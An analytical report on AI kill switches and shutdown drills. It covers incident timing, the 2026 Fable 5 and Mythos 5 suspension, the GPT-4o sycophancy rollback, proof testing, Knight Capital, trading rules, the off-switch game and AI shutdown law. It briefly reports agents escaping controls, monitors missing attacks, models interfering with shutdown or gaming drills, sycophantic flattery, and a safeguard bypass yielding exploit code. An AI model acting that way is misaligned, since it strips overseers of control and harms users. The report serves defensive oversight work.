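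The best choice depends on the fault. Throttling is nearly useless if a single answer can do serious damage, and restriction requires knowing which function is at fault. Returning to an earlier version often disrupts users least, but it works only if the supplier has kept that version ready, it still works with the rest of the product, and it doesn't have the same fault. A sudden stop can itself be dangerous when the system controls something moving, such as the Cruise taxi.

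Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone who orders a stop should know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify that it has worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial chatbot, the appropriate measure is to block an account or an internet address. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several companies may have to take broader measures together. Responders who first ask these questions during an incident will lose time looking up contact details.

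### Switching a model off and deleting it

A provider that switches off a model stops its servers from running it but keeps the parameters in storage, so it can restart the model later, perhaps with new safeguards. To delete the model, the provider has to erase every stored copy, including backups and any copies at cloud companies. After that it could not restart the model and would have to train a new one.

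The FTC ordered companies to delete models because it wanted to take away what they had gained from unlawfully collected data. In an emergency, deletion would not stop the harm any sooner than switching the model off. It could also destroy evidence, since investigators may need to run the model again in isolation to learn why it behaved as it did. Deletion does, however, prevent anyone from later restarting or stealing the erased copies.

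A developer cannot shut down a copy of a model that somebody else has downloaded. Anyone with the parameters and enough computing power can run their own copy (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). That copy does not need to contact the developer and may not need an internet connection. The developer can take the model off download sites, ask companies that host it to stop, and warn users, but these steps do not affect existing private copies. Meta was in this position when Chinese researchers used Llama for a military tool. The same problem arises when a customer runs a closed model on its own systems. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

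These copies are hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

Some researchers would build the shutdown mechanism into the chips instead. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data centre chip could require a keep-alive message every minute and stop working if the message did not arrive. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Such chips could stop a downloaded model without its user's cooperation. But older chips would lack the mechanism, every country that makes or uses advanced chips would need to adopt it, and attackers would try to defeat it. A fault or cyberattack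 that interrupted the keep-alive messages could also shut down hospitals' computers along with the rogue system.

### The timing rule

A stop mechanism limits only the harm that would have come after it takes effect. The harm before that is roughly:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the supplier of an AI scribe releases a faulty update to all the hospitals that use it. Clinicians sign off 1,000 notes an hour, and one in 50 now leaves out an allergy, so the fault produces 20 dangerous notes an hour. For simplicity, assume the rate is the same day and night. It takes 30 hours for enough complaints to reach the supplier, four hours for managers to agree to withdraw the update, and one hour for engineers to do it. By then there are 35 × 20 = 700 dangerous notes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

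| Change | Calculation | Dangerous notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 hours × 20 | 700 |
| Engineers act in six minutes instead of an hour | 34.1 hours × 20 | 682 |
| A manager on call decides in half an hour | 31.5 hours × 20 | 630 |
| The supplier confines the update to one-tenth of users while managers decide and engineers act | 30 hours × 20, then 5 hours × 2 | 610 |
| An automatic check finds missing allergies within two hours | 7 hours × 20 | 140 |

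A faster off switch barely helps in this case, because almost all the delay comes from detecting the problem. It would help more in automated trading, where losses are obvious at once and mount quickly; Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute in 2012. The supplier must also find and correct the notes it has already produced, since withdrawing the update does not change them.

Releasing the update to a small group of hospitals first would reduce the rate of harm, but it could also delay detection. If the supplier notices the fault only after a certain number of complaints, and one-tenth of the hospitals have the update, the complaints will take about ten times as long to arrive. The total harm could then be much the same. A staged release works best with a check that doesn't depend on how many people have been harmed.

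The rule also underestimates harm that accelerates. Suppose an AI agent breaks into one organisation an hour and people need seven hours to stop it. At a steady rate, it will have broken into seven organisations by then. If each break-in gives it credentials for others and its rate doubles every hour, it will have broken into about 183. Responding one hour sooner would prevent one break-in at the steady rate and about 92 at the accelerating rate.

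OpenAI limits how long staff can take to decide whether to stop an AI agent. It changed its procedures for responding to alerts after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A monitoring model reads other models' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. According to Axios, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a dangerous agent does not keep running because a responder is undecided. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which suggests that detecting danger earlier matters far more here than deciding a few minutes faster.

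Detection remains unreliable, however. In tests for its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The 30-minute rule never takes effect for attacks that the monitoring misses. Vermeer adds that a company loses money and ground to competitors when it shuts down a system, so managers may look for reasons to delay using even a simple switch.

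### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government took that choice away from Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took his concerns to senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

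An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It imposed export controls on both models, with financial and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic could no longer give access to any foreign national without a licence, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security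 concern.

The order concerned nationality because export law does. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on regulations that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The government had previously used these controls mainly for AI chips and had never enforced them to restrict access to a model. It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Anthropic objected to the decision but complied.

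Anthropic then cut off all users, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's email address, payment card and approximate location do not show their citizenship.

Business customers made the task even harder. A company may send requests from hundreds of employees through one account, or build the model into a product for its own customers, so the person making a request might never have had an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that internal tools and autonomous agents can also pass a foreign national's request to a controlled model.

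*We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (IsDown, 2026) reproduces the suspension notice that Anthropic posted on its status page at about 8:50 p.m., three and a half hours after the letter. Anthropic could not complete the withdrawal alone. At 9:26 p.m., AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). Early the next morning, the web hosting company Netlify reported that its customers' requests to Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru, *AI Gateway*, 2026). Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so customers who had prepared an alternative could switch.

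If a provider cannot check whether a limit applies to each user, it can only obey an order to enforce that limit immediately by shutting the system down for everyone. The government restricted who could use two models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide as a result. More time might have helped, because Anthropic could have asked customers to verify their users. But asking millions of people for passports would create a large new store of sensitive data, and would still not identify everyone who used the models through another company's product.

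A narrower limit became workable once the government defined it by organisation. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. A provider already knows which organisations hold its accounts, so it can enforce such a list without finding out every user's nationality. Officials who want a partial stop should therefore choose a category the provider can already distinguish, even if it fits their legal powers less neatly.

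The two sides never agreed on how serious the weakness was. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic called it narrow. Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. Those results weaken the case for an emergency withdrawal, since the same help was available elsewhere. But they do not show what Fable 5 might have produced in response to other prompts, and the government did not publish its evidence.

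Anthropic solved the problem by blocking a specific capability. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It might have made the suspension unnecessary if it had existed on 12 June, but Anthropic and the government needed about two weeks to develop and review it.

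The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, first on its own services and then on the cloud platforms. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. A hospital in Dublin, for example, could lose its AI scribe because of an American order about a weakness unrelated to medicine.

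### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 went quite differently, because the company chose both the measure and its timing. The update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the sequence:

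| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update to users |
| By Sunday 27 | Concluded from feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation |
| Monday 28 | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

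OpenAI responded to the problems with its GPT-4o update in stages. New instructions to the model reduced much of the harm within hours, while engineers prepared the slower replacement. OpenAI then restored the old version, first for free users and then for paid users, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT's users, about 500 million at the time, could keep using it throughout.

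OpenAI's rollback took much longer than Anthropic's suspension because Anthropic only had to refuse requests, while OpenAI had to move an enormous volume of traffic to another version without overloading it or introducing new faults. A provider that wants to return to an earlier version quickly has to keep enough computing capacity ready for it, which is expensive. OpenAI could take a day because the change to the system prompt had already reduced the harm and nobody had set it a legal deadline.

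Most of the delay was in detection, as in the scribe example. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to conclude that something was wrong. It could have known sooner, because some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so it went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release, even when the measurements look good.

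## Testing a stop mechanism

A stop mechanism can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it until something goes wrong. Many chemical plants have the same problem with their safety instrumented systems, in which a sensor detects dangerous pressure and a controller signals a valve to close. If the valve is stuck open, the plant runs normally until the pressure rises and the valve fails to close.

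*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how operators should look for such faults. Some faults are obvious, for instance when a broken sensor shuts down the plant for no reason. Others would prevent a shutdown, and if the system's own diagnostics miss them, they stay hidden until somebody tests the system or needs it. A proof test is a periodic test that operates the device to find these hidden faults so that the operator can repair them.

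### The failure formula

Engineers measure a safety device by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when the plant needs it. For a single device, the formula is:

average probability of failure on demand = rate of hidden dangerous faults × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If faults arise at a constant rate λ (lambda), the probability that the device has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is roughly λt when λt is small. Over a test interval T, this approximation rises steadily from zero to λT, so its average is λT/2.

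Suppose a shutdown valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 2 in a million per hour, or about one every 57 years.

| Test interval | Calculation | Average probability of failure | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (8,760 hours) | 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 | 0.0088 | 1 in 114 |
| One month (730 hours) | 0.000002 × 730 ÷ 2 | 0.00073 | 1 in 1,370 |

With the same valve, monthly tests cut the probability that the shutdown fails from 0.0088 to 0.00073, a factor of 12. International standards grade safety functions on a four-level scale, reproduced in guidance from the Norwegian university NTNU and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The higher probability falls in level 2 and the lower one in level 3.

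HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to devices that the plant needs no more than once a year, and assumes that repairs take little time. The operator should also test the device much more often than the plant needs it, or a real emergency will probably reveal a fault before a test does. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also assumes that the device is "as good as new" after each test.

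An AI provider blocks accounts every day, so it will soon notice if that control breaks. But it may never have had to withdraw a model from all its servers and every cloud company at once. It therefore needs proof tests mainly for the broad measures it rarely uses.

A fault rate is also harder to find for software. A plant operator can use failure data from many similar valves, which wear out in similar ways. Software does not wear out, and a stop mechanism for an AI service is more likely to break because somebody changes something around it. Engineers might add a group of servers that the shutdown script does not cover, or the only person with the right permission might leave the company.

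Suppose such a fault arises once every two years on average. The mechanism would be broken about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests. (For yearly tests, the simple formula gives 25%, which is slightly too high because λT is no longer small.) The fault rate is invented, but a company that changes its software every week should test the mechanism more than once a year, and also after any change that could affect it.

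### What a partial test misses

Operators often cannot test the whole device. HSE gives the example of a valve in a plant that shuts down only every four years. Closing the valve fully would stop production, so between shutdowns the operator moves it only part of the way. This partial test finds some faults and misses others:

| Fault | Rate per year | Does the partial test find it? |
|---|---|---|
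| The solenoid that releases the valve does not work | 0.005 | Yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve does not close completely | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown faults | 0.006 | No |

With only a full test every four years, the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2, or 0.032. If the operator adds a partial test every three months, the faults that this test can find contribute only 0.009 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or about 0.001. Only the full test can find the other faults, so they still contribute 0.007 × 4 ÷ 2, or 0.014. The total falls to about 0.015, and more frequent partial tests could not reduce it below 0.014.

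HSE lists several reasons why tests miss faults. Some devices work only once, such as the canisters of powder that suppress an explosion. Operators cannot test others while the plant is running, or without endangering workers. Some faults cannot be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method is too weak.

AI operators have similar reasons to avoid full tests. A supplier that switched off its scribe in every hospital during clinic hours might cause the mistakes it wanted to prevent, so it will rely mostly on partial tests, such as revoking a dummy account or stopping one server. Neither would reveal that the routing software restarts the model elsewhere, or that nobody at the cloud company answers the phone at night. The supplier should list the faults that its partial tests cannot find and schedule full tests to find them, even if only rarely.

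### How many drills are enough

Suppose an AI company holds a shutdown drill every month for a year, and all 12 succeed. If the mechanism fails independently with probability p in each drill, the chance of 12 successes in a row is (1 − p)^12. This is about 5% for a failure rate of 22%, so at 95% confidence the company can rule out only failure rates above about 22%. A mechanism that fails one time in five would have about a 7% chance of passing all 12 drills.

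| Successful drills in a row | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 59 | 5% | About 5 years |
| 100 | 3% | Over 8 years |
| 299 | 1% | Nearly 25 years |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 successful drills in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If one drill fails, it needs 473 drills in total.

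These figures assume that every drill is an independent test of the same mechanism. If the company replaces its routing software after 200 drills, it cannot simply add later drills to the earlier total. Drills held on a weekday morning, with staff who know the date in advance, are also weak evidence of what would happen at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

Drills are much better at finding faults than at proving reliability, because a single failed drill shows that the mechanism can fail. A company that wants stronger evidence of reliability can test the parts separately. Software can revoke 300 dummy credentials in a few minutes, and the company can then use full drills mainly to test the people, contracts and connections between the parts. Plant engineers similarly calculate the probability of failure for the sensor, the controller and the valve and add the three together, which gives a meaningful total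 only if they have included every part.

### Knight Capital

Automated trading offers the closest legal model for testing the shutdown of software, partly because of a very expensive failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

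Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and never retested the function.

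When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it therefore kept sending out small orders without checking whether it had already filled the original ones. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them, and lost more than $460 million.

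In the 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the warning "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing on the main monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

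Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A shutdown drill would have shown that nobody knew how to stop the router or who should decide to, though it probably would not have revealed the old code.

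An earlier accident at Knight shows that drills can themselves cause losses. In October 2011 the company tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using artificial data. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using the test data to produce real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

### Rules for trading firms

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so they did not notice that a control was missing. The chief executive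 certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule.

EU law is more specific about stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and several of its articles could be adapted for AI services:

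- **Article 9:** every year, the firm assesses its trading systems, its approval procedures and its continuity plans, and writes a validation report. Its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm corrects any deficiencies.
- **Article 10:** as part of this assessment, the firm tests its systems and controls at twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months, without affecting live trading.
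- **Article 12:** the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order.
- **Article 14:** the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market, and must test its continuity plans every year.
- **Article 16:** monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds. The firm must also test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

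The articles depend on one another. Kill functionality cancels only unfilled orders, so it would not have removed the shares that Knight had already bought. The continuity plans in Article 14 must therefore also cover how the firm will manage its remaining positions. A kill switch also helps little if staff take 45 minutes to use it, so Article 15 requires a throttle that automatically disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. With a sensible limit, this throttle might have stopped Power Peg almost at once.

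These duties still seem to apply as the Commission wrote them. Better Regulation's *Article 9 Annual self-assessment and validation* lists no known changes to that article since January 2018, and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, relied on the same requirements in guidance from February 2026. The UK has its own version, and the handbook of its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), shows an October 2025 update to the chapter that contains Articles 9 and 12. Firms that trade in both markets should therefore check both texts.

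### What supervisors have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Their self-assessments were better than those in its 2018 review, and all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. However, some firms had left parts of the rules out of their self-assessments. Some ran simulations that did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's simulations. The published findings do not cover whether the firms' kill functionality works.

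ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed an EU-wide inspection of pre-trade controls, which supervisors carried out after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA found practices "often divergent and not always robust". Its guidance is not binding, but three of its recommendations would suit AI services well:

- A firm should consider retesting an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch, replacing an outside supplier or retraining a machine learning component.
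- It should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large, untested change.
- It should be able to suspend an algorithm that another company supplies without needing that company's consent.

A hospital could write the last of these into its contract for a scribe. ESMA also wants firms to check the combined size of the small orders against the original order, the check that Power Peg no longer had.

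The same faults keep recurring at American brokers. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, reported in *Direct Market Access Controls* (2019) that it was still finding many of the problems it had described in 2017 and 2018. According to Mondaq (2024), FINRA's 2024 report again described firms without preset capital limits. Knight had lacked a firm-wide limit of this kind 12 years earlier. An annual review and a chief executive's signature evidently do not guarantee that a control exists. The European rules are better in that they specify what a firm must be able to stop and how hard it must test its controls. But they too rely mainly on firms to assess themselves, and Article 9 does not require firms to publish the results.

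### When the system can respond to the switch

All these methods assume that the system does not change its behavior because of the stop mechanism. A valve works the same way during an inspection as at any other time, and Knight's router did not resist being shut down. The assumption may fail for an AI system that can understand that somebody may shut it down. In tests, some language models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down.

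This possibility undermines the drill statistics. The calculation for 299 drills assumes that each one is a fair sample of what would happen in an emergency. A system that can distinguish drills from real shutdowns, and resists only the real ones, could pass all 299 drills and still fail in an emergency. The failure formula has a similar weakness because it assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, whereas a system that disabled its own stop mechanism would probably do so shortly before somebody needed it.

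### The off-switch game

Whether an AI system has a reason to resist being shut down depends on what it is trying to achieve and how sure it is that its actions serve that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this mathematically in a simple interaction between a robot and a human. A robot considering an action can take it without allowing the human to intervene, for example by disabling the off switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off.

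The robot in the model wants whatever the human wants but is not certain what that is. Suppose it thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

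Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human knows something the robot does not. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even though nobody has given it a rule about off switches.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, they permit a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e.

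| Human error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Robot's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

The robot does better by waiting as long as e is below 0.4, the probability that the action is bad. When gains and losses are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should defer whenever the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

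### Objections to the game

The same arithmetic shows how fragile the result is. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for a faultless human is worth 9.9. The robot then does better to act alone if the human errs more than 1% of the time. Even with a faultless human, it would act alone if waiting reduced the payoff by more than 0.1, for instance because of the delay. *The Off-Switch Game* states that its result requires an uncertain robot and a human who is at least somewhat rational.

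*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the outcome as a fine balance. A robot has less reason to allow a shutdown if it is too sure of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational, but a robot that is too unsure will defer so often that it is of little use. A hospital would stop using an AI scribe that asked permission to write every sentence. Developers would then be under pressure to make the system more confident, which weakens its reason to defer.

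The robot may also be overconfident. Suppose it believes it is right 99% of the time but is actually right only 60% of the time. It would ignore a human who errs 30% of the time, even though waiting for that human would be worth 3 and acting without waiting would be worth only 2. The off switch matters most when the system is wrong about something important, and the game gives the least protection when the system is wrong about its own reliability.

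The 2017 paper also rebuilt the model as a game with incomplete information, in which chance first determines how much the human values the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) accepts that this is more rigorous but calls the setting artificial. It instead uses a game in which the human sends the robot a message, and it considers people with limited rationality and people who cannot rank one outcome against another. It finds that the human has no incentive to lie. This helps answer the worry that a robot would have less reason to heed people if it suspected them of bluffing. Human error remains a problem, though, because an honest message can still be mistaken.

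The most serious objection is to the 2025 paper's explicit assumption that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. If a robot instead values finishing its task at 10, acting is worth 10, and waiting is worth less if there is any chance that the human will refuse. The human's decision gives this robot no information relevant to its objective. Developers cannot yet verify which kind of objective a large language model has learned in training. The game is therefore better as an argument for designing systems that remain uncertain about what people want than as evidence that an existing system will accept a shutdown.

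An operator should design shutdown drills for a system that might not cooperate. The stop mechanism should run on machines and accounts that the AI system can't change, and the operator should confirm from outside the system that it has stopped, rather than asking it. Some drills should use the same commands, people and timing as a real shutdown, with nothing in the system's instructions or files to reveal the test. A capable system might still recognise the drill, so keeping the mechanism out of its reach is safer than relying on its good behaviour in earlier tests.

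### What a shutdown drill should measure

Some proposed laws would require shutdown exercises. These drills should measure the time to stop, completeness, side effects and recovery, because a result of only "passed" or "failed" is of little use. The table applies these measures to an imaginary drill by a company that supplies AI scribes to many hospitals. The company plants a harmless fault one evening and waits for its staff to notice.

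| Measure | What the company records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Time from the fault to the alert, the decision and the last output | Alert after 20 minutes and decision after 35; most servers stop after 41 minutes, the last after 90 |
| Completeness | Copies still running when staff first report success, and what they can still do | 199 of 200 copies have stopped; one still drafts letters for a hospital |
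| Side effects | Effects on other services, data, patients and staff | 14 unfinished transcripts lost; clinicians write their own notes |
| Recovery | Time until safe service resumes, and checks that no test settings or damaged records remain | Service returns after three hours; staff repair two records |

The clock should start when the fault begins. If the company started it when the manager gave the order, the drill would leave out detection and decision, which took 34 of the 35 hours in the earlier example of the faulty scribe update. The clock should stop when the last copy stops. In the imaginary drill, a report that "most servers stopped within 41 minutes" would be true, but one hospital would have received faulty letters for another 49 minutes.

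The percentage of copies stopped is also not enough to measure completeness. If 199 out of 200 copies stop, but the remaining one belongs to an AI agent with stolen credentials, it may be able to start more. The company can check completeness by sending test requests through every route that customers use, including the cloud companies, and comparing the results with network traffic and computing bills. The bills may show routes that were missing from the company's list and therefore weren't tested.

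Side effects influence whether anyone will use the mechanism. A manager who knows that a shutdown will lose 14 transcripts can decide quickly, while one who fears that it might disable the whole hospital will hesitate. The drill should therefore include the fallback, with clinicians writing their own notes. Some drills should take place at busy times, or at least under a simulated heavy load. Waymo's requests for human confirmation worked for single cars but overwhelmed its staff when hundreds of cars needed help at once. Article 10's test at twice the recent peak is a reasonable starting point for AI services too.

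Recovery is the easiest measure to neglect, because by then staff regard the drill as over. Knight's loss from leftover test data is a reason to make somebody responsible for declaring the system back to normal. The company should also check that it has restarted the intended version and that the original fault has not come back.

Real withdrawals of AI models provide some of these figures, but they are hard to compare. For example, Anthropic took three and a half hours to announce the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That time included reading a legal order, deciding how to comply and carrying out the decision, so it does not show how fast the technical controls were. The announcement also does not establish when the last copy stopped responding. In a drill, a company can time each step separately and choose an evening when few customers need the model.

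## Legal duties and powers to shut down AI

Laws on shutting down AI have to establish who must be able to stop a system and who may order it stopped. Politicians use "kill switch" for both the ability and the authority, although either can exist without the other. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, but the American government had no law written for ordering a withdrawal and used export controls instead. An official could also have the power to order a shutdown that the company has never prepared for.

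| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop a system | Who may order a stop | Testing before an emergency | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models | Before the system goes on the market | Law, but the companies' duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
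| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that offer very expensive models | The secretary of homeland security | None required | Introduced in the House in July; not passed |
| California's recommendations | Developers of large AI systems | The state | Developers demonstrate that they can shut down | Published in November; not law |
| UK amendment NC12 | Data centre operators | A government minister | Regular emergency exercises | Not law; the Commons had not considered it by 3 June |

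### The AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the people who oversee them a stop button or a similar procedure that stops the system in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping can itself do harm, as it did when the Cruise taxi tried to pull over. For an AI scribe, a safe state might mean saving the unfinished transcript and telling the clinician that the recording has ended.

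Unlike Article 14, Articles 20 and 26 can require providers and deployers to stop a system. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall can include disabling it for customers who already have it.

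If a high-risk AI scribe left out patients' allergies, the hospital would have to stop using it, even if the supplier called the fault minor. The supplier and the hospital would both have to respond without waiting for official instructions. But both have reasons to delay, so the Act also gives public authorities the power to intervene.

Article 79 lets a national authority give a company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaches the Act. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Article 93 gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, and a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

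The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26(5) concern high-risk systems and do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission could therefore require a provider to withdraw a model even though the Act never expressly required that provider to build a stop mechanism. The provider of a hosted model should have little trouble complying, since it can refuse requests, but the order would not stop copies that people have already downloaded.

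Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and those tests should cover the stop procedure. The Act doesn't set an interval for repeating the stop test afterwards. A hospital that wants yearly or monthly drills will have to ask for them in its contract.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with both the ability to stop an AI system and the power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would give the main role to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

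The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that contains one;
- it offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

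A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could meet all three. A developer that only publishes a model for download, or that keeps a model for its own staff, probably would not.

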